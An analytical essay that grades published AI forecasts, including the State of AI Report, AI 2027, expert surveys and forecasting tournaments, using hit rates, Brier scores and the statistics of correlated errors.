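The State of AI Report has graded 69 forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial ones. Someone who had predicted, for each forecast, that it would not fully come true would have been right 36 times, or 52%.

The forecasters can answer that most of their forecasts concern unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover, so a rival who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen scores well but gives readers no useful information. This is true, but they didn't attach probabilities to their forecasts, so nobody can work out how much skill they have shown. A cautious rival who gave every forecast a 25% chance would have a Brier score of 0.30, where lower is better. The forecasters would beat that with 0.25 if they thought each forecast was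 50% likely, but would do worse, with 0.35, if they thought each was 80% likely.

Many of their misses were right about the direction but wrong about the date. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. Their 2023 forecast that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model was also early. They accept these as failures because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Other misses were not about timing. For example, they expected investment in humanoid robots to tail off, but it didn't.

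With half credit, they scored 75% on what companies would build and adopt, 63% on research, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment for the reports from 2018 to 2024. Like Schmidt, they did better on the technology than on other people's reactions to it. But the geopolitics score comes from only four forecasts, and if one of the two misses had been a hit, it would have been 63%.

### How fast AI 2027 came true

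AI 2027 is easier to grade than most scenarios because it contains many numerical predictions with dates. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared 15 of them with what had happened. It estimated a pace for each, where 100% means events were on schedule and 50% means they were moving half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%.

That figure depends on how the authors averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 individual scores is 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors instead averaged within categories first, which lowered their own grade to between 58% and 66%. They had good reasons to do this: they didn't want one topic to carry nearly half the weight, and they most wanted to know how capable AI was becoming, which they thought computing power was a poor guide to.

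They had to make a similar choice about time horizons. Time horizons at an 80% success rate were growing at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their April 2025 model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. Measured against the graph they had published, which contained an error, the figure was 66%. Readers in 2025 had seen only the graph, so 66% is the fairer grade for the published forecast, but 104% is more useful for deciding whether to trust the model.

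The lowest grade, 17%, was for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up research on AI software. A post in the newsletter Second Thoughts argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast. Two of the scenario's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, replied that the 17% was easy to misread because it measured progress from their original estimate of uplift in April 2025, which they had since lowered.

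For example, suppose forecasters believe AI makes research 30% faster and predict that the figure will reach 60%. They later decide that the starting figure was 5%, and it then rises to 35%. It has gained the 30 points they predicted, but measured from the original 30%, it has gained only 5 points, or 17% of the predicted increase. The newsletter's author accepted the correction and edited the post. The low grade still reflects a real mistake, because the authors had overestimated what AI could already do when they wrote the scenario.

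The authors used the pace of 0.65 to adjust their dates. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of the rise since February is real, because the leading companies' revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction. But the project had also dropped its benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor one about SWE-bench, and its predictions about computing power in late 2025. The February and August figures are therefore based on different lists of predictions, so the difference between them doesn't measure only a change in pace.

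Their worst miss in August was predicting that a survey would show more public attention to AI, when it showed no change. They wondered whether they had picked a bad measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. People who work on AI all day can't easily judge public attention from their own impressions, so this should still be scored as a miss. It probably shouldn't count when scoring their predictions about the pace of technical progress, though, because AI doesn't improve faster when more people talk about it.

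The authors assessed the scenario's descriptive passages more loosely. They judged most of them to be on pace, with comments such as "seems fairly accurate" and no scores. They admit that one passage, on how companies train a model to follow instructions, was already true when they published it. In another, they predicted that companies would update their models frequently instead of finishing them. They cited more frequent releases as support, but a reader who had expected daily or weekly retraining gave the prediction only a B or B minus.

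Some descriptive predictions clearly failed. The scenario gave the leading company a lead of three to nine months, but in February the authors estimated the real lead at zero to two months. In August they said that the chapter on China "seems more of a miss", because the government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects. The same chapter predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind, which was close to a measured gap of about seven.

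### The authors' own changing dates

The AI 2027 scenario runs somewhat faster than its authors expected, so scoring the scenario doesn't score their forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained in April 2025 that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the story in 2027 because he still thought it the most likely single year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had roughly a one-in-five chance of moving at least that quickly. If events moved at 80% of the scenario's pace, that wouldn't show that the authors had been too optimistic.

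Their medians have moved in both directions since publication. In this table, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would fire all its human software engineers to keep.

| Date of forecast | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated coder, Kokotajlo | Automated coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
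| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | | | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project attributes Lifland's move in July 2025 to corrections in the group's model and to evidence that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains why he and Kokotajlo then reversed course. METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had thought, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. By November Lifland and colleagues were predicting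 a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

A forecaster who never changes a predicted date is ignoring new evidence, so a revision is not in itself an admission of error, although critics sometimes treat it as one. If people could predict the direction of a forecaster's next revision, the forecaster should already have made it, so a record with revisions in both directions is a good sign. It also helps to compare a forecaster's revisions with other people's. The forecasting company FutureSearch found that the Metaculus community, Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford also moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and that among the people it followed only Todd moved his earlier.

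Frequent revisions make it easier to claim success afterwards. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 in January 2025 and 2030 that November, so he or his admirers could point to a good forecast if AGI arrived in either year. A grader can prevent this by weighting each forecast's score by how long it stood. If someone gives an event a 40% chance for 200 days and then 80% for 100 days, and it happens, the final forecast alone scores an impressive 0.04. The weighted average is 0.25, which is no better than saying 50% throughout.

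Graders also need to score each author's forecasts separately. When a reader praised the group for moving its median for full automation of coding from 2027 to 2031, one author replied on the AI Futures Project's blog that his own shift was more like 2027 to 2029.

### Why audits of the same period disagree

Some audits disagree only in how they describe the same delay. In autumn 2025 *Checking in on AI-2027* called the scenario's predictions for mid-2025 "substantially vindicated" and said that progress was about a month behind. But the scenario had come out only in April. If a step predicted to take four months takes five, progress is at 80% of the predicted pace, and a two-year scenario would finish six months late at that rate.

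Larger disagreements come from the choice of forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had logged 11 forecasts by September 2026. Five had been settled, and only one of those had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The misses were Hinton on radiologists, Amodei on code, Musk on AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. By its own description, the site logs "the loudest public predictions", which are usually loud because they are extreme. If a hundred people guess a number and newspapers print the five highest guesses, those five will mostly be too high even if the average guess is correct.

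*2025 in AI predictions* has the same problem, because it graded a convenience sample of 12 forecasts about 2025. It marked one correct and one partially correct, and nine of the other ten had expected too much of AI. The reviewer warns that people who make notable short-term predictions tend to be the ones who expect AI to be impressive. A different sample could have given the opposite impression. The survey that underestimated revenue by about half also overestimated SWE-bench, predicting 88% by the end of 2025 against an actual 81%, so whether its forecasters seem too optimistic or too cautious depends on which measure an auditor checks.

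Two graders can also set different tests for the same claim. AI Forecast Ledger marks Hinton's forecast as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That is a fair test of his advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't measure whether AI read scans better than they did. AI Forecast Ledger also marks Altman's forecast about agents as a miss, while the AI Futures Project rated as "fairly accurate" the claim that AIs in 2025 would function more like employees. The AI Futures Project cited Claude Code, a coding agent that was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year by September 2025.

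Partial credit gives graders still more freedom. The State of AI Report predicted a US backlash against data centres that would affect the 2026 election results. Opposition did become a campaign issue, but the authors gave the forecast only a partial hit because of the clause about results. A stricter grader could consider that clause the hard part of the forecast and mark all of it a miss.

The same freedom in scoring applies to an independent tracker of 53 predictions from AI 2027. About a year after the forecast was published, the tracker listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The strictest count would include only the confirmed predictions, giving 14 of 53. A looser count would add those ahead of schedule or on track, giving 27 of 53. The loosest would also drop the emerging and not yet testable predictions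 from the total, giving 27 of 31.

| Set of grades | Strictest count | Middle count | Most generous count |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, all 69 forecasts | 48% | 57% | 67% |
| State of AI Report, the ten made in 2025 | 20% | 45% | 70% |
| AI Futures Project, pace of AI 2027 in February 2026 | 58% | 65% | 84% |
| Independent tracker, 53 predictions from AI 2027 | 26% | 51% | 87% |

Any of these averages can also hide a pattern. On the tracker, most predictions about what AI could do were behind schedule, but some about security had come true early. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found thousands of unknown software flaws about a year before an AI in the scenario was due to have such abilities.

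A scorecard for the second anniversary of *Situational Awareness* rated eight of the essay's major claims. Three were on track, covering the growth of AI's abilities, computing power and investment. One was wrong, the claim that freely available models would fade, because the best of them were only about three to six months behind the leaders. Two were still open, including AGI by 2027, and two were too early to grade. The scorecard left out the essay's revenue forecast. Counting that as a miss would change the tally from three on track and one wrong to three on track and two wrong. An "on track" rating is also a prediction about how the claim will turn out.

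In November 2026, two assessments of AI 2027 reached opposite conclusions, but both could be right because they measured different things at different companies. Naam found that, for work inside OpenAI, the length of task AI could do with 80% success had grown far more slowly between June and October than the scenario projected. Lifland and colleagues used METR's estimate of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's progress and concluded that this acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

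### Marcus's record

Sceptics' records should be scored the same way. Of the 12 forecasts, *2025 in AI predictions* marked only one fully correct, Marcus's forecast that no single system would manage more than four of his and Brundage's ten tasks by the end of 2025. But a simple rival forecaster would have made the same forecast. Even Brundage had bet only on eight tasks by the end of 2027, so he had no reason to expect five from one system two years earlier. If Marcus gave his forecast a 95% chance and a typical optimist gave it 80%, his success favours him over the optimist by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

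Marcus was also right to offer a bet against Musk's forecast for the end of 2025, but wrong to call AI mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy", so he was right on two of three predictions. All three were predictions that something wouldn't happen, so someone who knew nothing about AI and always answered no would have the same score. His forecast for 2026 is that domestic robots such as Tesla's Optimus "will be all demo and very little product". The year ends in less than four weeks, but he and his critics could still disagree about how many robots in homes would be more than "very little product".

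### How little a short record can show

One hit out of five is only limited evidence that a forecaster is poor. If a forecaster is right half the time, five forecasts can turn out in 32 equally likely ways. One of these has no hits and five have exactly one, so the forecaster will score one or fewer 6 times in 32, or about 19% of the time. Exactly one hit is 41% likely for someone who is right only a fifth of the time and 16% likely for someone who is right half the time. That is a likelihood ratio of 2.6, which is enough to lower a reader's opinion of the forecaster but far from conclusive.

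The five settled forecasts on AI Forecast Ledger also came from five different people, so the 20% isn't any one person's hit rate and is of almost no use in deciding whether to believe Amodei's next forecast or Musk's.

Longer records are better, but even they are imprecise. The State of AI Report got 48% of its 69 forecasts right under strict scoring, but its underlying hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 60%. Its yearly scores range from 44% to 75% with half credit, but each is based on only six to ten forecasts, so the differences between years are probably mostly luck. It takes about 200 forecasts to reliably distinguish someone who is right 60% of the time from someone who is right half the time, and hardly anyone has made that many checkable forecasts about AI.

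These calculations assume that the forecasts are independent, but forecasts about AI rarely are. Many of AI 2027's predictions about coding, revenue and research will come true together if progress speeds up and fail together if it stalls, so its 15 numbers count as fewer than 15 independent tests.

### Precise forecasts and vague ones

A scoring system that counts only hits rewards people for making vague predictions. Someone who said in 2025 that AI would keep improving and companies would find it useful has a perfect record, while AI 2027 has a list of published errors. But AI 2027 would have been much more useful to an investor or a government. Its figure for OpenAI's revenue was only about 10% too low. Where its timeline was too fast, readers could measure the error and adjust the later dates, which they couldn't do with a prediction that AI would keep improving.

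Anthropic said it expected powerful AI, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt gave this about a 6% chance. He thought Anthropic deserved some credit for making a prediction, but wished it had been more precise and had included intermediate milestones, so that people could have seen before 2027 whether it was on track.

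Precision deserves credit because it makes a forecast more useful and makes it easier to show when the forecaster is wrong, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely to be true. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wrote the scenario because they knew of no good ones that tried to follow events all the way through. But each added event makes the whole scenario less likely to happen, just as each of deBoer's 17 conditions makes the full list less likely to hold.

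A precise forecaster who is wrong should rank above a vague one if they stated their uncertainty honestly and their forecast came closer to the truth than a simple rival forecast did. AI 2027 passes this test on revenue and fails it on SWE-bench. Someone who names an exact date, claims to be certain and misses by years has done worse than a person who said nothing, because other people may have planned around the date. A vague claim that could not have failed should be left out of the score rather than given half marks.

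## What groups of forecasters got right and wrong about AI

Few people make enough checkable predictions about AI to show whether they are skilled or just lucky. Surveys and tournaments help because they put the same questions to many people at about the same time. Readers can then compare AI researchers, professional forecasters and the public without worrying that one group picked easier questions. In the several exercises that now have results, most groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, but their forecasts about the economy have held up well so far.

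### AI researchers in 2016 and 2022

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists by what year AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, judged that ten of the milestones had happened by February 2023 and that the scientists had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.19. Levermore also calculated that expecting every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, or to come 1.5 times sooner, would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27.

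This is a respectable result, but part of it was easy to achieve. Somebody who knew only that about nine of the 32 milestones would happen, and gave each milestone a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. The scientists' knowledge of which tasks would come first therefore improved their score by only about 0.03. The grading was also uncertain, because the survey asked when a task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried, and outsiders often can't tell. Levermore thought the number of milestones met could be anywhere from 7 to 15.

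Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with about 740 researchers, most of them new. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found that this group did far worse. Nine milestones arrived before its median date and none arrived late. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. Some had already happened before the survey. For example, the median researcher expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, but an AI had beaten a champion of that tournament in 2019. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey ended, passed five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

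Alexander suspects that many researchers in both surveys named a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. He cites Platt's law, the writer Charles Platt's observation that people always seem to put transformative AI about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the median shift in the researchers' predicted dates was three years. The dates would have moved six years later if researchers had kept giving the same number of years, and not at all if they had kept to the same dates. In 2016 researchers thought a moderately hard task was five to ten years away, which was about right. In 2022 they gave much the same answer about tasks that were months away. The 2016 group may therefore have scored well partly by luck.

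In mathematics, the median forecast moved in the right direction but was still far off. In 2016 the median date for AI to prove theorems as hard as those in top mathematics journals was 2066. In 2022 it was 2037, still about 11 years later than OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In December 2024 another survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer, Todd reports, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems, Navier-Stokes, 21 months after the survey.

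Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like these may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. The 2023 survey's organisers checked for this and found that most groups responded at similar rates. Having too many optimists would also have made the predicted dates too early, so it doesn't explain why the dates for mathematics were far too late.

### How wording moves an answer by decades

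The 2016 survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. It asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and when they could do the same for every *occupation*. The median answers were 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations, 77 years apart, although Grace regarded these as two versions of the same question. One possible reason for the gap is that the occupation question came after a list of specific jobs, which may have led people to imagine the hardest ones.

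People also give different answers when asked for a year than when asked for a probability. In 2016 researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 40 years. When the survey instead asked how likely this was within 40 years, the median answer was 30%, though consistent answers would have given 50%. Levermore checked ten narrower tasks and found that asking for a probability implied a later date for only five, the same date for three and an earlier date for two.

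Professional forecasters can be inconsistent too. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a survey that followed a 2022 forecasting tournament. AI specialists gave a 15% chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a single year. They gave a 5% chance of growth above 15% in any year up to 2100. The second figure should have been at least as high as the first, because the period up to 2100 includes the period up to 2070. The words "transformative AI" apparently made the same growth seem three times as likely.

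Analysts' choices can also shift the forecast dates. AI Impacts explains that to draw a single curve from a survey, analysts must fit a probability distribution to each person's answers and then combine the distributions, and that both steps require judgement.

A reader can avoid some of this trouble by comparing answers to the same question over time. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and the median for all occupations moved from 2164 to 2116. The two medians are still 69 years apart, but both moved earlier after ChatGPT appeared. That shift is better evidence of what researchers had learned than either date is of when human-level AI will arrive.

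### Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament

A superforecaster is someone with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or so. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Thirty-two of the experts specialized in AI, and the rest studied nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. For four months the participants made forecasts, argued about them in teams and revised them, with prizes for good written arguments. They made their last changes on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

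By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were clear. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to do:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
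| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and AI experts both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters expected less on every AI question. But over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were almost equally accurate. Experts also expected more progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but they were less accurate there. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

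Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individually, however, they failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend either. One reason may be that people had too much to do. *The Extinction Tournament* quotes a participant who wanted to concentrate on a few central disagreements about AGI and complained that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 topics. The organisers asked him to focus on at least 15, so participants may have given some of these probabilities only a few minutes' thought.

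### A survey of AI enthusiasts

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its followers around the start of 2025 to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI analysed answers from 421 people, most of whom had found the survey through X or a newsletter. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Such a group might be expected to overestimate AI more than most others would.

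| Measure | End of 2024 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
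| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion (an outdated figure) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These are the best benchmark forecasts in any of the exercises, but the enthusiasts' near-perfect median of 40% on FrontierMath owes a lot to OpenAI's announcement of a model called o3 while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. People who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts.

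They did worse at predicting how dangerous OpenAI would consider its own models. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting independently, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It raised all three. Many respondents had doubted that a model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to show much about the forecasters' accuracy.

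Respondents were further off on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and Epoch AI calculates that the real one was about $6.4 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, but many respondents expected it to double or triple, so even with the right starting figure they would have predicted at most about $19 billion.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the vast majority of its forecasts predicted far less progress than the heads of AI laboratories did. The median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, and a 60% chance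 by 2040. This was an easier target than the one in the December 2024 survey, because help alone would have been enough. OpenAI announced its Navier-Stokes proof in September 2026.

The experts also disagreed widely, which the median alone didn't show. A quarter of them put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. The forecasts in the top quarter look much better now.

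*Introducing LEAP*, one of the panel's summaries, said that the average expert gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario, in which AI would outcompete any software engineer and write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize by 2030. A reader objected that the summary had probably misreported the experts' answers.

In April and May 2026 the panel again forecast AI's impact on society by 2040, one of its original questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the forecasts on a ten-level scale, on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Over nine months the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups.

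They also gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than the experts, 2047 against 2050. Both dates are easy to misread because they assume that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The question first asked how likely that was, and the median answer was 80%. An expert who gave the median probability and the median date would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and at 50% only by about 2057.

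AI nearly reached one of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey had even closed. When the survey opened on April 20, the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate was about 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, and the superforecasters' was 3.5 hours. On May 8, METR reported a model with a time horizon of 3.1 hours.

### Todd's audit

In October 2026 Todd compared about 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, though Todd thought only slightly. Todd, a LEAP panelist, also scored his own forecasts. Three fell within the ranges he had given, and the other two, including one on FrontierMath, were much too low.

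| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above the average in every group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
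| Annual revenue rate of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (AI 2027) | About $65 billion |

The audit came before the deadlines for some of these forecasts. As with Cotra's early grading, this skews the count, because a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until the year is over. But the pattern is too consistent for the timing to explain all of it, since the first two outcomes in the table date from 2025.

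Todd's verdict on company leaders is more debatable. He allows up to 18 months when they say "six months", which moves the deadline for Amodei's forecast about AI-written code to September 2026. By then the forecast was true of all useful code at Anthropic but far from true of code everywhere. Musk's and Suleyman's forecasts would need even more leniency to count as correct. So the leaders' record looks good mainly on what models can do inside their own companies, and Todd's rule shouldn't be applied to their forecasts about everyone else's jobs.

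Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and they were right. Todd wrote in March 2025 that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while." Forecasters could be right about this and still underestimate revenue because an extra $100 billion a year, though very large for two young companies, is only about 0.3% of a US economy of around $30 trillion.

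Forecasters in an earlier tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus made similar errors. They underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, measures of published research and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis on the website of the funder Open Philanthropy. People seem more willing to believe that everything around AI will change soon than that test scores will rise as quickly as they do.

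Economists still expect AI to have modest effects on economic growth. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* summarises a 2026 survey of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. If AI progresses moderately, all four groups expect it to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to annual growth over the next five years. Even if it progresses rapidly, only the AI specialists expect growth above 4% a year.

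The forecasts of a normal economy deserve credit, but they don't help much in deciding whom to trust about 2030. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 and someone who expects it in 2060 could both have predicted a normal economy in 2026. The result counts against people who predicted mass automation by now, but it doesn't help settle most other disagreements.

### Why most forecasters expected too little

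Superforecasters usually start with a base rate, and AI's history suggested slow progress. Hadshar reports that in the 2022 tournament, teams arguing for later dates pointed to the poor record of earlier predictions of advanced AI, including those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil. They also worried that people impressed by recent progress were ignoring the longer history. These arguments were sensible, and on hydrogen and carbon capture, similar caution made superforecasters more accurate than experts. It failed on AI because the models of 2023 to 2025 improved much faster than AI had in most earlier decades.

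Starting from base rates can explain why superforecasters' estimates were lower than experts', but not why the experts' estimates were also too low. An essay co-written by the journalist Kelsey Piper concluded that language models' progress in 2022 and 2023 surprised both AI researchers and superforecasters. Some researchers gave a date for AI mastering poker that was eight years after it had already done so. They probably hadn't followed parts of AI outside their own speciality; they weren't relying too heavily on history.

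Todd's explanation of his own errors better fits the forecasts of 2025 and 2026. Like him, many forecasters probably predicted a pace between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since. LEAP's time-horizon forecast from April 2026 is a good test of this. It predicted a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months. That is close to the doubling time METR first measured in early 2025, before it was clear that progress had accelerated. If the panelists had used a doubling time of four months, as Kokotajlo did that spring, they would have predicted more than six hours. The faster trend was about two years old by then, but the typical panelist apparently still expected it to end.

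Some forecasters also made an arithmetical mistake. Todd says he didn't fully appreciate that, when a model improves steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can reflect as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and predicts another two points for the next step will be badly wrong once the score reaches 10%. Todd had corrected for this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate. But even good forecasters who knew about the recent surprises could underestimate progress. Ajeya Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, but according to *Hurtling through 2026*, her January forecast for METR's time horizon looked clearly too low by early March.

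Forecasters may also have made fewer separate mistakes than the tables suggest. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and Epoch AI thinks this may be because they all partly measure the same general ability. A forecaster who underestimates that ability will predict scores that are too low in mathematics, coding and computer use, so the three errors come from one mistake.

Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If *n* forecasts have errors with an average correlation of *r*, together they contain about as much information as a smaller number of independent ones:

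equivalent number of independent forecasts = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 between them are equivalent to about 1.8 independent forecasts. A table in which all ten are too low would therefore be much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than it appears.

The four AI results from the 2022 tournament favour the experts over the superforecasters, but how strongly depends on whether the results were independent. The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying those likelihood ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, and a reader who began with no preference should be 98% sure that the experts understood AI better. If the four results were one surprise, the ratio would be only about 2.5 to 1, and the same reader should be about 72% sure. The second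 figure is probably closer to the truth, because three of the four results were scores that the same language models achieved and the fourth also tested mathematics.

Talking to each other may have made the forecasters' errors even more alike. During the tournament, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' estimates of when advanced AI would arrive fell by 38%. The spread of the AI specialists' estimates grew by 35%, though only nine of them answered that question.

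A shared error doesn't explain everything, since the enthusiasts in the AI Digest survey were too high on software fixes and too low on computer security in the same year. Still, it makes the record of the past 18 months a weaker guide to future errors. A forecaster who had been too low on ten independent questions would probably be too low on the next one, but forecasters who all underestimated one acceleration might now have adjusted, as the superforecasters on LEAP seem to be doing. If progress slows in 2027, they could all be too high. It would be reasonable to give more weight to the recent trend than superforecasters usually do, especially on benchmarks, but a mistake to add a large correction to every new forecast.

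### Short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk

The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped that short-term questions would show whose views on catastrophe deserve the most trust. They compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their estimates of various dangers by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the correlations were all close to zero, meaning that the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about the long run as the least accurate.

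This result is partly due to the test's limits, because most of the 38 questions weren't about AI and participants' scores on them differed little. But the AI Digest survey had a similar result. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Even people who agree about next year's test scores can disagree about what will follow from them.

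Long-term risk estimates may also reflect temperament. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* found that participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons too, although knowledge of one of these dangers teaches people little about the others. Those who best predicted other participants' views gave lower estimates for every kind of catastrophe. They may have had better judgement, or may only have known what most participants thought.

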